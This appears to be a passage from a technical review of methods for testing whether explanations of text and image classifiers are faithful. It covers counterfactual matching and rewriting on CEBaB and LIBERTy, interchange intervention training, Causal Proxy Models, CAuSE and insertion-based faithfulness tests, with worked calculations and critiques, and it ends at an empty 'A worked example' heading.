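The encoder should rank them in that order of similarity to the original. There are six ways to pair the four sets, and the loss has a term for each pair. With one text from each set, a term is:

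loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the original's similarity to the text that should rank higher, s₋ is its similarity to the other text, and τ is set to 0.1. If s₊ is 0.9 and s₋ is 0.7, the loss is 0.13. If the values are swapped, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the embeddings to correct the order.

To explain a new review, the method picks the most similar review in the pool that has the required concept value. This takes 0.03 seconds for one review and 0.27 seconds for a hundred, about 900 times faster than ChatGPT. Before it can do this, the method needs a labelled pool, a training run for each concept and up to ten rewrites of each training review. The same encoders can then be used for any model being explained, whereas Causal Proxy Models, which were also scored on CEBaB, need a new explainer for each model.

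Gat and colleagues tested both methods on CEBaB by using them to explain five models: three fine-tuned classifiers and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the error averaged over the three distances, the five models and 24 concept changes. The last column uses the average effect from ten comparison reviews instead of one.

| Source of the comparison review | One review | Ten reviews |
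|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewrite by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match by the trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match by concept labels (Approx) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match by a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Match by an encoder trained to predict the stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the required value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

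Rewriting was clearly better than matching on this benchmark. Among the matching methods, averaging over several reviews mattered at least as much as selecting them carefully. Averaging ten random reviews gave a lower error than using one review chosen by Approx, and nearly as low an error as using one chosen by the trained encoder.

Training the encoder on ChatGPT's rewrites also made little difference with the ordinary pool. The L2 error was 0.65 with the rewrites and 0.66 without them. A pool of roughly 730 reviews probably contains few close counterparts. When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited versions to the pool, the encoder usually found them, and the average error fell to 0.09. The method therefore seems most promising for large pools, which they did not test.

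### The order-faithfulness theorem

Some explainers give scores on an arbitrary scale, so it makes no sense to compare their size with a measured effect. Gat and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. An explainer S is order-faithful if, for any two concept changes, its expected score is higher for the first exactly when the first has the larger CaCE:

E[S(change 1)] > E[S(change 2)] ⇔ CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2)

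They prove that an explainer that uses approximate counterfactuals is order-faithful for every process that generates texts. They also prove the result mentioned earlier, that a hidden confounder can lead an explainer that uses only observed data to rank two changes in the wrong order.

The proof of the first half is short. Let x′ be the true counterfactual and x̃ the approximation. The definition of an approximate counterfactual requires that

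f(x̃) = f(x′) + error, where the error averages zero.

The average of f(x̃) over all texts then equals the average output under the intervention. The explainer's expected score for a change is therefore the CaCE of that change, so ordering changes by expected score also orders them by effect.

The result depends on the errors averaging zero, which the proof assumes rather than derives from how the rewrites are produced. Suppose that making the waiter friendly truly adds 0.4 stars on average and making the room quiet adds 0.5. If ChatGPT tends to make the whole review more cheerful when it edits the service, and this adds another 0.2, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.5, which ranks the two changes in the wrong order. Averaging more rewrites would remove random errors, but it wouldn't remove this one because it shifts the estimate in the same direction on average.

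Whether the condition holds also depends on the model being explained. If ChatGPT's rewrites are longer than the originals, the error may average zero for one classifier but not for another that responds to length. The theorem gives a good reason to want accurate counterfactuals, but it can't show that any particular method produces them.

In the proof of the second half, the confounder's influence cancels out in ordinary data. Suppose friendly service adds 1.0 stars to a model's rating and a quiet room adds 0.6. Now add a hidden variable, good management, and suppose that well-managed restaurants always have friendly waiters and badly managed ones never do. Define a new model:

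new rating = old rating − 0.8 if the waiter is friendly + 0.8 if the management is good

In the observed data, the two adjustments always cancel, so the new model gives the same ratings as the old one. An explainer that sees only these data must give the same scores as before and rank service first. An intervention that makes the waiter friendly leaves the management as it was, so the 0.8 is subtracted with nothing to offset it. The true effect of service is now 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 stars, less than the 0.6 for a quiet room. (The formula in the paper has a sign error that would increase the first effect. Swapping the concept's two values, as here, fixes it.)

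The example needs a model that responds to management separately from service. The proof gives the model access to the hidden variable, while a real text classifier could respond to it only through traces in the text. Matching also relies on the model's outputs for existing reviews, which are identical in the two worlds, so a hidden confounder of this kind would distort its estimates too.

### Texts generated from known equations

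Nobody can check whether the errors in human or machine edits average to zero when the true counterfactual is unknown. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) made the counterfactual known by inventing the process that generates the texts. Equations determine the values of the concepts, and GPT-4o writes a text from those values, a persona that supplies personal details such as hobbies, and a template that supplies the structure.

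One of the three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants. The equation for education, with results limited to the range 0 to 3, is:

education = round(0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise)

The numbers are codes for categories, and Toker and colleagues do not present the equation as a fact about the world. Suppose an applicant's three codes add up to 3 and the noise is 0.2. Then 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 = 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. To find the counterfactual for a change of gender from female (0) to male (1), they take three steps:

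- Keep the applicant's noise values, persona and template.
- Set gender to 1.
- Rerun the equations and have GPT-4o write the new statement.

Education becomes 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 = 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. The change can then affect work experience, certificates and other concepts that depend on education. GPT-4o generates the statements at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next token. With random sampling, the two statements would also differ by chance, and nobody could hold those differences fixed.

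The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has a different prediction task:

- Workplace violence: from an interview with a nurse, predict whether the nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence. The causal graph is adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota.
- Disease detection: from a forum post about symptoms, predict migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Here the label causes the concepts, since the disease produces the symptoms.
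- CV screening: from a personal statement, predict one of three levels of quality.

Thirteen annotators rated the plausibility of the counterfactuals at 4.44 out of 5 and found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts. For the personal statements, the share was only 85%.

### Scores and rankings on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen 2.5 model on the generated data, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without training. They report an error score, which is the average of the three distances from CEBaB, and an order-faithfulness score. Order-faithfulness measures whether the explainer correctly identifies, for each output class, which of two concept changes to the same text raises the class's probability more, and a perfect score is 1.

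The table gives averages over the models and datasets, except for LEACE, which removes a concept from the hidden states. Toker and colleagues ran LEACE only on the disease data with the three fine-tuned models.

| Explainer | How it works | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | match by a DeBERTa trained on the prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | match by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
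| Approx | match by predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | match by a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | match by a DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting | Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | erases the concept from the hidden states | 0.65 | 0.46 |

An eighth explainer, ConceptSHAP, gives only overall rankings of the concepts. Its rankings matched the true order in 33 to 45% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, compared with 78 to 88% for FT Match.

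Even FT Match, the best explainer, leaves a lot of error, and one model lowers its average. FT Match searches with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and one of the five explained models is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. The error was 0.16 for that model but 0.39 for Qwen, about 0.41 for Llama and 0.48 for GPT-4o. The general sentence encoder had almost the same error for Llama. An encoder that closely resembles the explained model is evidently a good guide to it, but such an encoder isn't always available.

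FT Match's success is also hard to reconcile with CEBaB, where matching with an encoder trained to predict the star rating was no better than choosing a random review. That failure makes sense because matching on the predicted rating nearly holds the rating fixed, which is not allowed under the causal graph. Toker and colleagues describe their matching results as in line with the earlier ones, but on this point the results are opposite. Toker and colleagues did not test the encoder that Gat and colleagues trained.

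### Why rewriting fell behind

On CEBaB, rewriting had about half the error of matching, but on LIBERTy it did worse than every matching method. Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB measures how well a language model imitates human editors, since both make small changes to an existing text. The best rewriter on CEBaB was a small T5 model trained on human edits, which gives their argument some support. They say rewriting fails on LIBERTy because the language model doesn't know the process that produced the text.

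That explanation fits the personal statements, where a rewriter cannot know that an invented equation ties gender to education, but it fits the disease data poorly. Five of the seven symptoms there affect no other symptom, so the correct counterfactual is the same patient's post with one symptom changed, which is what a rewriter tries to produce. Yet rewriting had its highest error on this dataset (0.67, versus 0.47 for violence and 0.52 for CVs).

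Differences in wording may be a larger part of the problem. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch, so much more than the concept can change. In one published example, changing an applicant's socioeconomic background from low to medium produces a statement that also adds leading teams and increasing client engagement. A classifier that rewards leadership would respond to these additions, and LIBERTy would count the response as an effect of socioeconomic background. This is correct by the benchmark's definition, since GPT-4o is part of the process, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the classifier is biased against poorer applicants.

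Matching had an advantage because its comparison texts were all also written by GPT-4o, whereas the rewrites came from Gemini. The matching methods also averaged over three texts, which Gat and colleagues had found to help every method. The chosen prompt named both mediators and confounders. Toker and colleagues say it performed best, but in their own test its error was 0.57, against 0.54 for a prompt that listed all the concepts. This difference is too small to have changed the overall result.

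Random guessing should give an order-faithfulness score of about 0.5, but rewriting scored 0.10 for Llama on the disease data. A score that far below chance suggests that ties count as errors, which would penalize an explainer whenever it estimates the same effect for two changes.

Toker and colleagues answer the objection that their equations are unrealistic by pointing out that a faithful explainer should report whatever the model responds to, even a correlation that exists only in invented data. This defends the measured effects well, but it doesn't guarantee that explainers will rank the same way on real texts. CEBaB has real reviews but uncertain counterfactuals, while LIBERTy has exact counterfactuals for synthetic texts. Both benchmarks seem to favour explainers whose comparison texts resemble the benchmark's own. CEBaB is probably the better guide for choosing an explainer for a classifier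 of short, real texts, while LIBERTy is more relevant when the inputs come mostly from language models.

### Sensitivity to demographic concepts

Toker and colleagues also use the known counterfactuals to measure how strongly each model responds to a concept. For each text, they add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which gives at most 2, and then they average over texts. The "True effect" column gives the same quantity for the label in the equations.

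| Changed concept | True effect | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, CVs | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Age, CVs | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Certificates, CVs | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Race, nurses | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Gender, nurses | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Department, nurses | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 |

They conclude that proprietary language models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because developers trained them to be. But GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study, and its results are mixed. It responded weakly to gender and age in the CVs, but about as weakly to certificates, which are a legitimate reason to prefer an applicant. Its response to a nurse's race was stronger than the true effect. GPT-4o also never saw the training data, so it could not have learned the invented effects.

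Llama's sensitivity in the nurse interviews was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including gender, department and years of experience. Figures this uniform could be the result of rewording the interview rather than changing the concept. Having GPT-4o reword the texts without changing any concept would show how much of the measured sensitivity comes from wording alone.

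## Explainers trained by swapping internal states

Instead of rewriting a review, an experimenter can change one internal state of the network and leave everything else alone, but still has to choose a new value for that state. Zeros or random numbers may be unlike anything the network computes from real text. An interchange intervention uses a value that the network computed from another real input. The experimenter runs the network on that input, called the source, and records the state. The experimenter then runs the network on a different input, called the base, and overwrites the same state with the recorded value. (Researchers also call this activation patching, and use it to test explanations of language models.)

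### Two networks that add

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. They hypothesize that the network first computes x + y and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), x + y is 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying the state that holds this 9 into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12.

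Here are two tiny networks, each with two hidden states, that both add perfectly.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | x + y | x |
| State 2 | z | y + z |
| Output on (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| State 1 on (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 4 |
| Output on (1, 2, 3) with state 1 from (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

Swapping internal states can distinguish network A from network B, which no test on ordinary inputs can do. If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, network B gives the output that the hypothesis predicts after the swap only when the base and the source have the same y, which happens in one pair out of ten.

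Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the hypothesized algorithm's. For swaps of state 1, it is 100% for A and 10% for B. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if their outputs match after every swap of every intermediate step. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that study the inside of language models, adds the condition "under a given alignment". An alignment pairs each step of the algorithm with the internal states that are supposed to carry it out.

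A correct hypothesis can fail a swap test if its variables are badly aligned with the network's hidden states. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden state mixes both, and swapping one hidden state gives wrong outputs. Undoing the rotation before the swap and restoring it afterwards makes every swap give the right output. The paper's method, distributed alignment search, finds such rotations by gradient descent. Large networks have too many possible alignments to try one by one, and the Stanford AI Lab describes using probes and attribution scores to narrow them down.

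Perfect accuracy on a swap test doesn't establish what a state contains. Suppose a third network stores x and y separately in one state and adds all three numbers at the end. Copying that state from (4, 5, 6) into a run whose third number is 3 gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the network passes the test without storing x + y. Geiger and colleagues found a similar case in a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed in a single word, and one state passed every swap test for the relation between the two words, such as the fact that a dog is a mammal. Further analysis showed that the state stored the identities of the two words, not their relation.

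The result also depends on which swaps the researchers try. Three digits give only 1,000 possible inputs, so a computer can check all million ordered pairs, but nobody can check every pair of restaurant reviews. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate.

### Training a network with swaps

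Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the test into a training method called interchange intervention training. Its loss is:

loss = sum over pairs of inputs of the mismatch between the network's output after a swap and the algorithm's output after the same swap

After the swap in the table, Network B outputs 9 but the algorithm outputs 12, so training adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to 12. The correction passes back through both runs because the swapped value came from the source run. If the loss is zero for every pair, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment.

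The paper's smallest example is another network that outputs "true" only if both inputs are true. It is correct on all four possible inputs, but only 26 of the 32 possible swaps (81.25%) give the right result. A single training update raised this to 100% without changing any ordinary output. Some swaps put the network into a combination of states that no input could produce, so the training constrains more than the network's normal behaviour.

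In a larger experiment, an image model was given four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the others it had to output. Ordinary training gave 99% accuracy on the training images but 0% on new combinations of digits. Swap training gave 94% on the new combinations and raised interchange accuracy on them from 21% to 95%. The gain depended on also copying states between different grid positions. Without this step, accuracy was only 0.09%.

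Geiger and colleagues also trained BERT to judge the relation between sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread". When they added training sentences made by exchanging phrases, BERT's answers became perfect but its interchange accuracy was very low. A text model can therefore answer every question correctly without following the algorithm that seems to explain its answers. Swap training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%.

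Training with different alignments can also give different results, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) notes. The paper uses the method to predict blood sugar in people with diabetes.

Swap training makes an explanation true by changing the network to fit it. When a classifier must stay fixed, researchers can instead train a second network to explain it.

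### Removing a concept from the representation

An earlier method, CausaLM, also trains a second network, but it erases a concept instead of swapping it. For example, Feder and colleagues want to know how much a sentiment classifier for political news relies on adjectives, but the choice of adjectives depends on which politician the article is about.

They continue training a copy of BERT with two additional tasks. A small classifier tries to detect adjectives from BERT's representation of the text, and training changes BERT so that this classifier fails. Another tries to identify the politician, and training changes BERT so that it succeeds. The new representation should then contain no information about adjectives but still identify the politician. The estimated effect of the concept is:

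effect = sum over classes of | average probability with the original representation − average probability with the altered one |

If the average probabilities change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. Because of the absolute values, readers can't tell from this number whether adjectives made the predictions more positive or more negative.

Protecting the politician matters because erasing adjectives would otherwise also remove some information about the politician. Feder and colleagues argue that INLP, which erases a concept without protecting others, overestimates effects for this reason. CausaLM, however, alters BERT before BERT learns the sentiment task, so it compares two classifiers with different training. The second classifier may learn to make up for the missing adjectives by relying more on other words, which would make the adjectives' effect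 on the original classifier look too small.

### Causal Proxy Models

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* describes an explainer that can estimate the effect of changing a concept from one value to another. The explainer starts as a copy of the explained model, and training changes only the copy.

The training data are pairs of reviews that differ in one concept. One pair is the lobster review with the rude waiter and a human edit that makes the waiter friendly. The proxy is trained to reproduce the explained model's output on the edited review, given only the original review as input.

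Every proxy is trained with a mimic loss, which makes it behave like the explained model on ordinary texts. One version of the proxy learns about the change through an added token, and the other through a swapped hidden state. With CE standing for cross-entropy, the losses are:

- mimic loss = CE(explained model on the original, proxy on the original)
- added-token loss = CE(explained model on the edit, proxy on the original plus a token meaning "service becomes positive")
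- hidden-state loss = CE(explained model on the edit, proxy on the original with its service state copied from another review)

The other review can be about any restaurant, as long as it praises the service. For BERT, the researchers took one 768-number state in the tenth of its twelve layers and divided it into four slices of 192 numbers, one for each concept. The swapped slice contains the proxy's only information about the change in service, so training pushes the proxy to use that slice to store whatever information about service matters for the rating. The hidden-state version also has a smaller loss that trains a classifier to read each concept's label from its slice.

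The user can explain a new review without rewriting it by adding the token or swapping the slice, then subtracting the explained model's ordinary output from the proxy's output.

The table shows the errors for explaining BERT on CEBaB, the benchmark of edited restaurant reviews. Lower is better. The first row shows the best earlier explainer, chosen separately for each measure. "Sampled" pairs are two real reviews whose labels differ in only one concept.

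| Explainer | Training pairs | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results | none | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | human edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Proxy with added token | sampled | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy with added token | human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy with swapped state | human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

S-Learner hardly benefited from the same human edits, so more data alone does not explain the improvement. The quality of the pairs clearly matters, since about 20,000 human pairs gave much better results than about 75,000 sampled ones. But the test pairs are also human edits, so Toker and colleagues' objection that CEBaB rewards imitating the editors applies here too. For someone with only ordinary labelled reviews, 0.63 is probably the more realistic figure.

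Having GPT-3 rewrite each review often worked nearly as well as using a proxy. When the explained model was an LSTM, an older type of network, rewriting had a lower L2 error than the swapped-state proxy (0.49 against 0.54).

The researchers also retrained the swapped-state proxy with parts of its training left out. For BERT, removing the concept-label loss raised the L2 error only from 0.45 to 0.47, but removing the hidden-state loss raised it to 0.79. For GPT-2, choosing source reviews at random, whatever their concept labels, also raised the error, from 0.41 to 0.58.

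The slices only partly separate the concepts. When the researchers traced word importance through the noise slice in one review, "loud" was the strongest negative word. The service slice correctly highlighted "friendly" and "waiter", but also "delicious". In another test, they replaced the food slice with one from reviews that don't mention food. The correlation between food labels and predicted ratings fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for the other concepts changed too.

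### The same outputs by a different route

The hidden-state loss uses only the explained model's outputs, so the proxy can match them by computing something else. For example, network A would be a perfect proxy for network B, even though B has no state that holds x + y. Suppose an edit changes (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 3). B outputs 12 on the edited input. A also outputs 12 when it runs on the original input with the value of x + y copied from (4, 5, 6).

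This objection is not serious if we want to know how BERT's rating would change if the diner praised the waiter, because the L2 error tests that directly. The measured effect and the proxy's estimate are both calculated by subtracting BERT's output on the original review, so the error is the distance between BERT's output on the edited review and the proxy's output after the swap. However, the error is only measured on the kinds of edits in the benchmark, and a proxy that works differently from BERT could fail on others.

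The objection is decisive if the question is where or how BERT represents service. The results suggest that the proxy and BERT represent it differently. Using the original BERT as its own proxy and swapping the same slices without further training gave an L2 error of 0.80. The slices evidently did not carry the four concepts before training, so the division of concepts among slices is a property of the proxy.

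Because the proxy may reach its predictions by a different route from the original, the researchers propose replacing the original with the proxy. For BERT, the swapped-state proxy predicted ratings almost as well as the original (an F1 of 0.69 against 0.70). It also explained its own predictions more accurately than the original's, with an L2 error of 0.38 instead of 0.45. For RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the error fell from 0.47 to 0.37. Replacing the original doesn't help someone who has to explain decisions it has already made.

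### Sentences written from a hidden state

Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, applied swap training to written explanations. They explain classifiers that read an image together with a text, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. An encoder turns the image and text into a single vector, and a small final classifier turns the vector into class probabilities. Both stay frozen. The explainer has four parts:

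- A small network converts the vector into a form that GPT-2 can take as its first input.
- GPT-2, in its smallest version, writes the explanation.
- An aggregator adds up GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary across all positions in the sentence, then converts the totals into a vector of the original size.
- A replica of the final classifier predicts a class from this new vector.

Training minimizes the sum of four losses:

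- The language loss teaches GPT-2 to reproduce reference explanations.
- The simulation loss makes the replica's class probabilities match the final classifier's.
- The swap loss makes them match after the same neurons have been overwritten in both.
- The weight loss keeps the replica's weights close to the final classifier's.

After training, only the small network and GPT-2 are needed to write an explanation.

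People wrote the reference explanations for two of the three datasets. GPT-4o wrote those for the third, Hateful Memes, and annotators corrected many of the test explanations. The explainer learns from these explanations only when the classifier was right. When the classifier was wrong, which is when an explanation is most needed, training teaches the explainer to give the same class but not to explain the mistake.

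Bandyopadhyay and colleagues work through an example with three classes. On one input, the final classifier's probabilities are (0.10, 0.82, 0.08) and the replica's are (0.20, 0.65, 0.15). The simulation loss is the KL divergence between them:

0.10 ln(0.10/0.20) + 0.82 ln(0.82/0.65) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.15) ≈ 0.071

To compute the swap loss, the paper records the value of one neuron in each network on this input (0.67 and 0.37), then runs both networks on another input and overwrites the neuron with its recorded value. This gives probabilities of (0.56, 0.24, 0.20) and (0.36, 0.33, 0.31), and a divergence of about 0.083. The paper reports the two losses as 0.0307 and 0.0361 because it uses base-10 logarithms. In training, each step swaps a random 20% of the neurons.

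In this paper, the "base" is the input that supplies the recorded value, and the "source" is the input whose run produces the output. Geiger and colleagues reverse the two terms. The results are the same over all ordered pairs of inputs, but anyone who combines formulas from the two papers has to swap the names.

A more important difference is that Geiger and colleagues compare a network with a short algorithm that people can understand, while CAuSE compares the final classifier, neuron by neuron, with a replica of the same size. Even a perfect replica would be no easier to understand than the classifier itself, so the explanation's value depends on the sentence GPT-2 writes.

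### The counterfactual consistency score

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues wanted a test of faithfulness that doesn't depend on inserting words, because an image has no words to change. Their score, CCMR (Counterfactual Consistency via Multimodal Representation), takes three steps for each test example:

- Find the most similar test example that the explained classifier puts in a different class.
- Adjust the first example's vector until the final classifier gives it that other class.
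- Give the adjusted vector to the explainer and record the class that it predicts.

F1 measures how well the explainer's classes match those of the classifier it explains. Some adjusted vectors lead to incoherent text that contains no class, so the composite score is the harmonic mean of this F1 and the percentage of outputs that contain a class.

The table gives composite scores for some of the twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. The plain explainer uses only the language loss, and the simulation version adds the simulation loss. The e-SNLI-VE task is to judge whether a sentence follows from an image, and the VQA-X task is to answer a question about an image.

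| Dataset | Classifier | Plain | Simulation | CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | CLIP+MFB | 18.16 | 10.53 | 52.65 |
| Hateful Memes | VisualBERT | 38.85 | 40.69 | 51.50 |
| Hateful Memes | FLAVA | 4.45 | 45.23 | 25.06 |
| Hateful Memes | Qwen-VL | 55.43 | 65.56 | 66.02 |
| e-SNLI-VE | VisualBERT | 59.15 | 68.89 | 63.83 |
| VQA-X | VisualBERT | 11.35 | 9.89 | 40.22 |

CAuSE had the highest composite score in ten of the twelve combinations, all except FLAVA on Hateful Memes and VisualBERT on e-SNLI-VE. All runs used the same random seed, so narrow wins such as 66.02 against 65.56 mean little.

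The largest differences on Hateful Memes come mostly from how often the output contained a class. With CLIP+MFB, the plain explainer had a higher F1 than CAuSE (83.0 against 55.4), but only 10% of its outputs contained a class, compared with 50% for CAuSE. With FLAVA, CAuSE had a higher F1 than the simulation version (49.7 against 35.0), but only 17% of its outputs contained a class, compared with 64% for the simulation version. Hateful Memes has only two classes, so guessing would also achieve an F1 of around 50.

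On ordinary inputs, CAuSE usually reproduced the explained classifier's predictions well, with an F1 above 94 for all four classifiers on e-SNLI-VE. On VQA-X, its F1 ranged from 61.2 to 87.8 depending on the classifier. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also fine-tuned two much larger vision-language models to imitate the classifier, and one of them, LLaVA, reached an F1 of 94.1 on VQA-X. This conflicts with their report that both models did worse than CAuSE on every measure.

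A bigger limitation is that both scores depend only on the class, not on the reason that follows it. (The paper's text takes the class from GPT-2's output, while its pseudocode takes it from the replica.) For one antisemitic meme, the explainer wrote that it "promotes negative stereotypes about people who are Muslim". The agreement score counts this as a success because the class was correct.

Two other evaluations did consider the reasons. Annotators rated how coherently each explanation justified the classifier's prediction, on a scale from 1 to 5. CAuSE's explanations averaged 2.49 and the plain explainer's 2.29, though CAuSE's were less fluent (2.79 against 3.09). These ratings measure plausibility, since the annotators didn't know how the classifier had reached its prediction.

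In the other evaluation, a multimodal language model ranked the three versions by how well they fit the classifier's prediction and the words and image regions that LIME highlighted. CAuSE came first on all three datasets, with average scores of 1.01 to 1.15, where 1 is the score for a three-way tie. This is weak evidence that CAuSE's reasons are better, and it depends on how accurate LIME's highlights are.

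### Does the guarantee reach the sentence?

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also present a theorem that if the replica is identical to the final classifier, the whole explainer is a causal abstraction of the explained classifier. The proof relies on a lemma that swap training turns the language path (the small network, GPT-2 and the aggregator) into an identity map, which outputs the same vector it receives. They prove the lemma only for an idealized case with two-dimensional vectors, and the theorem also assumes that the encoder never gives two inputs the same vector.

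The lemma fails even in the idealized case. Suppose the final classifier uses the two numbers as its class scores, and the language path adds 1 to both. The vector (3, 1) becomes (4, 2). Class probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so they stay the same. They also stay the same after any swap, because every swapped number has had 1 added to it. The swap loss is therefore zero, even though the path is not an identity map. The theorem may still hold, since it needs the outputs to match and in this example they do.

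The more serious problem is that the guarantee doesn't cover what the sentence means. To be an identity map, the language path would have to preserve every number in the vector exactly. A sentence of seven or eight words can't hold that much information, but the word scores can, because they include small differences that never change which word GPT-2 writes. The aggregator reads the totals of those scores, which also discards word order. GPT-2 can therefore pass on the information without expressing it in the sentence, like the selector that signals a label through punctuation.

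Suppose someone changed GPT-2's dictionary so that it printed "green" wherever it now prints "black". Some of the explanations would then be about different colours, but the scores that reach the aggregator would not change, nor would the simulation, swap and weight losses, and the theorem would still apply. Only the language loss would get worse. That loss measures similarity to the reference explanations, so only training for plausibility ties the words to their meaning.

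Swap training may still improve the sentences indirectly, since GPT-2 has to process information from the explained classifier to satisfy the other losses. Finding out requires testing the reasons the sentences give. In one VQA-X example, the classifier answers yes to whether a storm is going on, and CAuSE's explanation is "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues see this as a sign that the classifier may rely on a shortcut, which would be a valuable discovery if true. They could have checked by adding colour to the photograph and running the classifier again.

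## Testing written explanations by changing the input

If a classifier really answers yes because a photograph is black and white, its answer should change when it is given a colour version. That check starts from an explanation, but researchers testing text models usually start by changing the input. In each trial, they record whether the change altered the answer (influence) and whether the new explanation cites the change (mention).

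### Insert a word and look for it

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test. In one of its examples from e-SNLI, a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and the model has to judge how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to this. It answers "neutral". When "blue" is added before "suit", the answer changes to "contradiction", and the new explanation is "A man is not a tall person." The explanation doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer, so the test counts it as unfaithful.

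Atanasova and colleagues trained small T5 language models to answer and explain questions from e-SNLI and two common-sense datasets. They trained a separate T5 editor to suggest insertions that fit a chosen answer. On each text, they tried 16 of the editor's suggestions and 16 random adjectives and adverbs.

Together, these insertions exposed at least one influential but unmentioned word in 31 to 37% of the e-SNLI texts and 43 to 59% of the others. These figures are not the share of explanations that are unfaithful, because a text counts if any one of its 32 insertions exposes such a word, and trying more insertions could raise the figures. A text also passes if no insertion changes the answer, but that isn't evidence about whether its explanation is faithful.

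Atanasova and colleagues argue that the explanation should mention the inserted word because inserting it changed the answer, even if the word only shifted the model's attention to another part of the text. That seems right if a faithful explanation has to report what the output depends on, since the output depends on the word even when its effect is indirect.

The researchers also tested whether the reasons in an explanation were sufficient for the model's answer, by building a new input from those reasons. One model explained a "neutral" answer with "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second sentence follows from the first. On e-SNLI, 17 to 24% of the explanations they could convert this way led to a different answer. The conversion relies on fixed sentence patterns, so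 it suits few other datasets.

### Explanations that repeat everything

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) raises two objections to the insertion test. An explanation that repeats the whole input always passes, because it mentions every inserted word. The test also ignores changes in probability that don't flip the answer, so a rise from 49% to 51% can count as influence while a rise from 1% to 49% does not.

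Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) measures influence by the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's answer probabilities before and after the insertion:

- TVD = ½ × sum over answers of | probability after − probability before |
- CCT = correlation between TVD and mention, over many insertions

With two possible answers, the rise from 49% to 51% has a TVD of 0.02, and the rise from 1% to 49% has a TVD of 0.48. CCT ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if explanations tend to mention the insertions that moved the probabilities most, and about zero if how much an insertion moved the probabilities is unrelated to whether the explanation mentions it.

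Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2. Each prompt included 20 solved examples with human-written explanations, which the models imitated. These results are for the largest model when it answered before explaining.

| Dataset | Influential words not mentioned | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA consists of common-sense questions with five options, and the task in ComVE is to identify which of two sentences violates common sense. The ECQA explanations rank as the most faithful under the insertion test but the least faithful under CCT. The human explanations in ECQA are long because they justify the right option and refute the others, and models that imitate them repeat much of the question. These models' explanations mention most inserted words, whether or not those words had any effect.

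### A worked example

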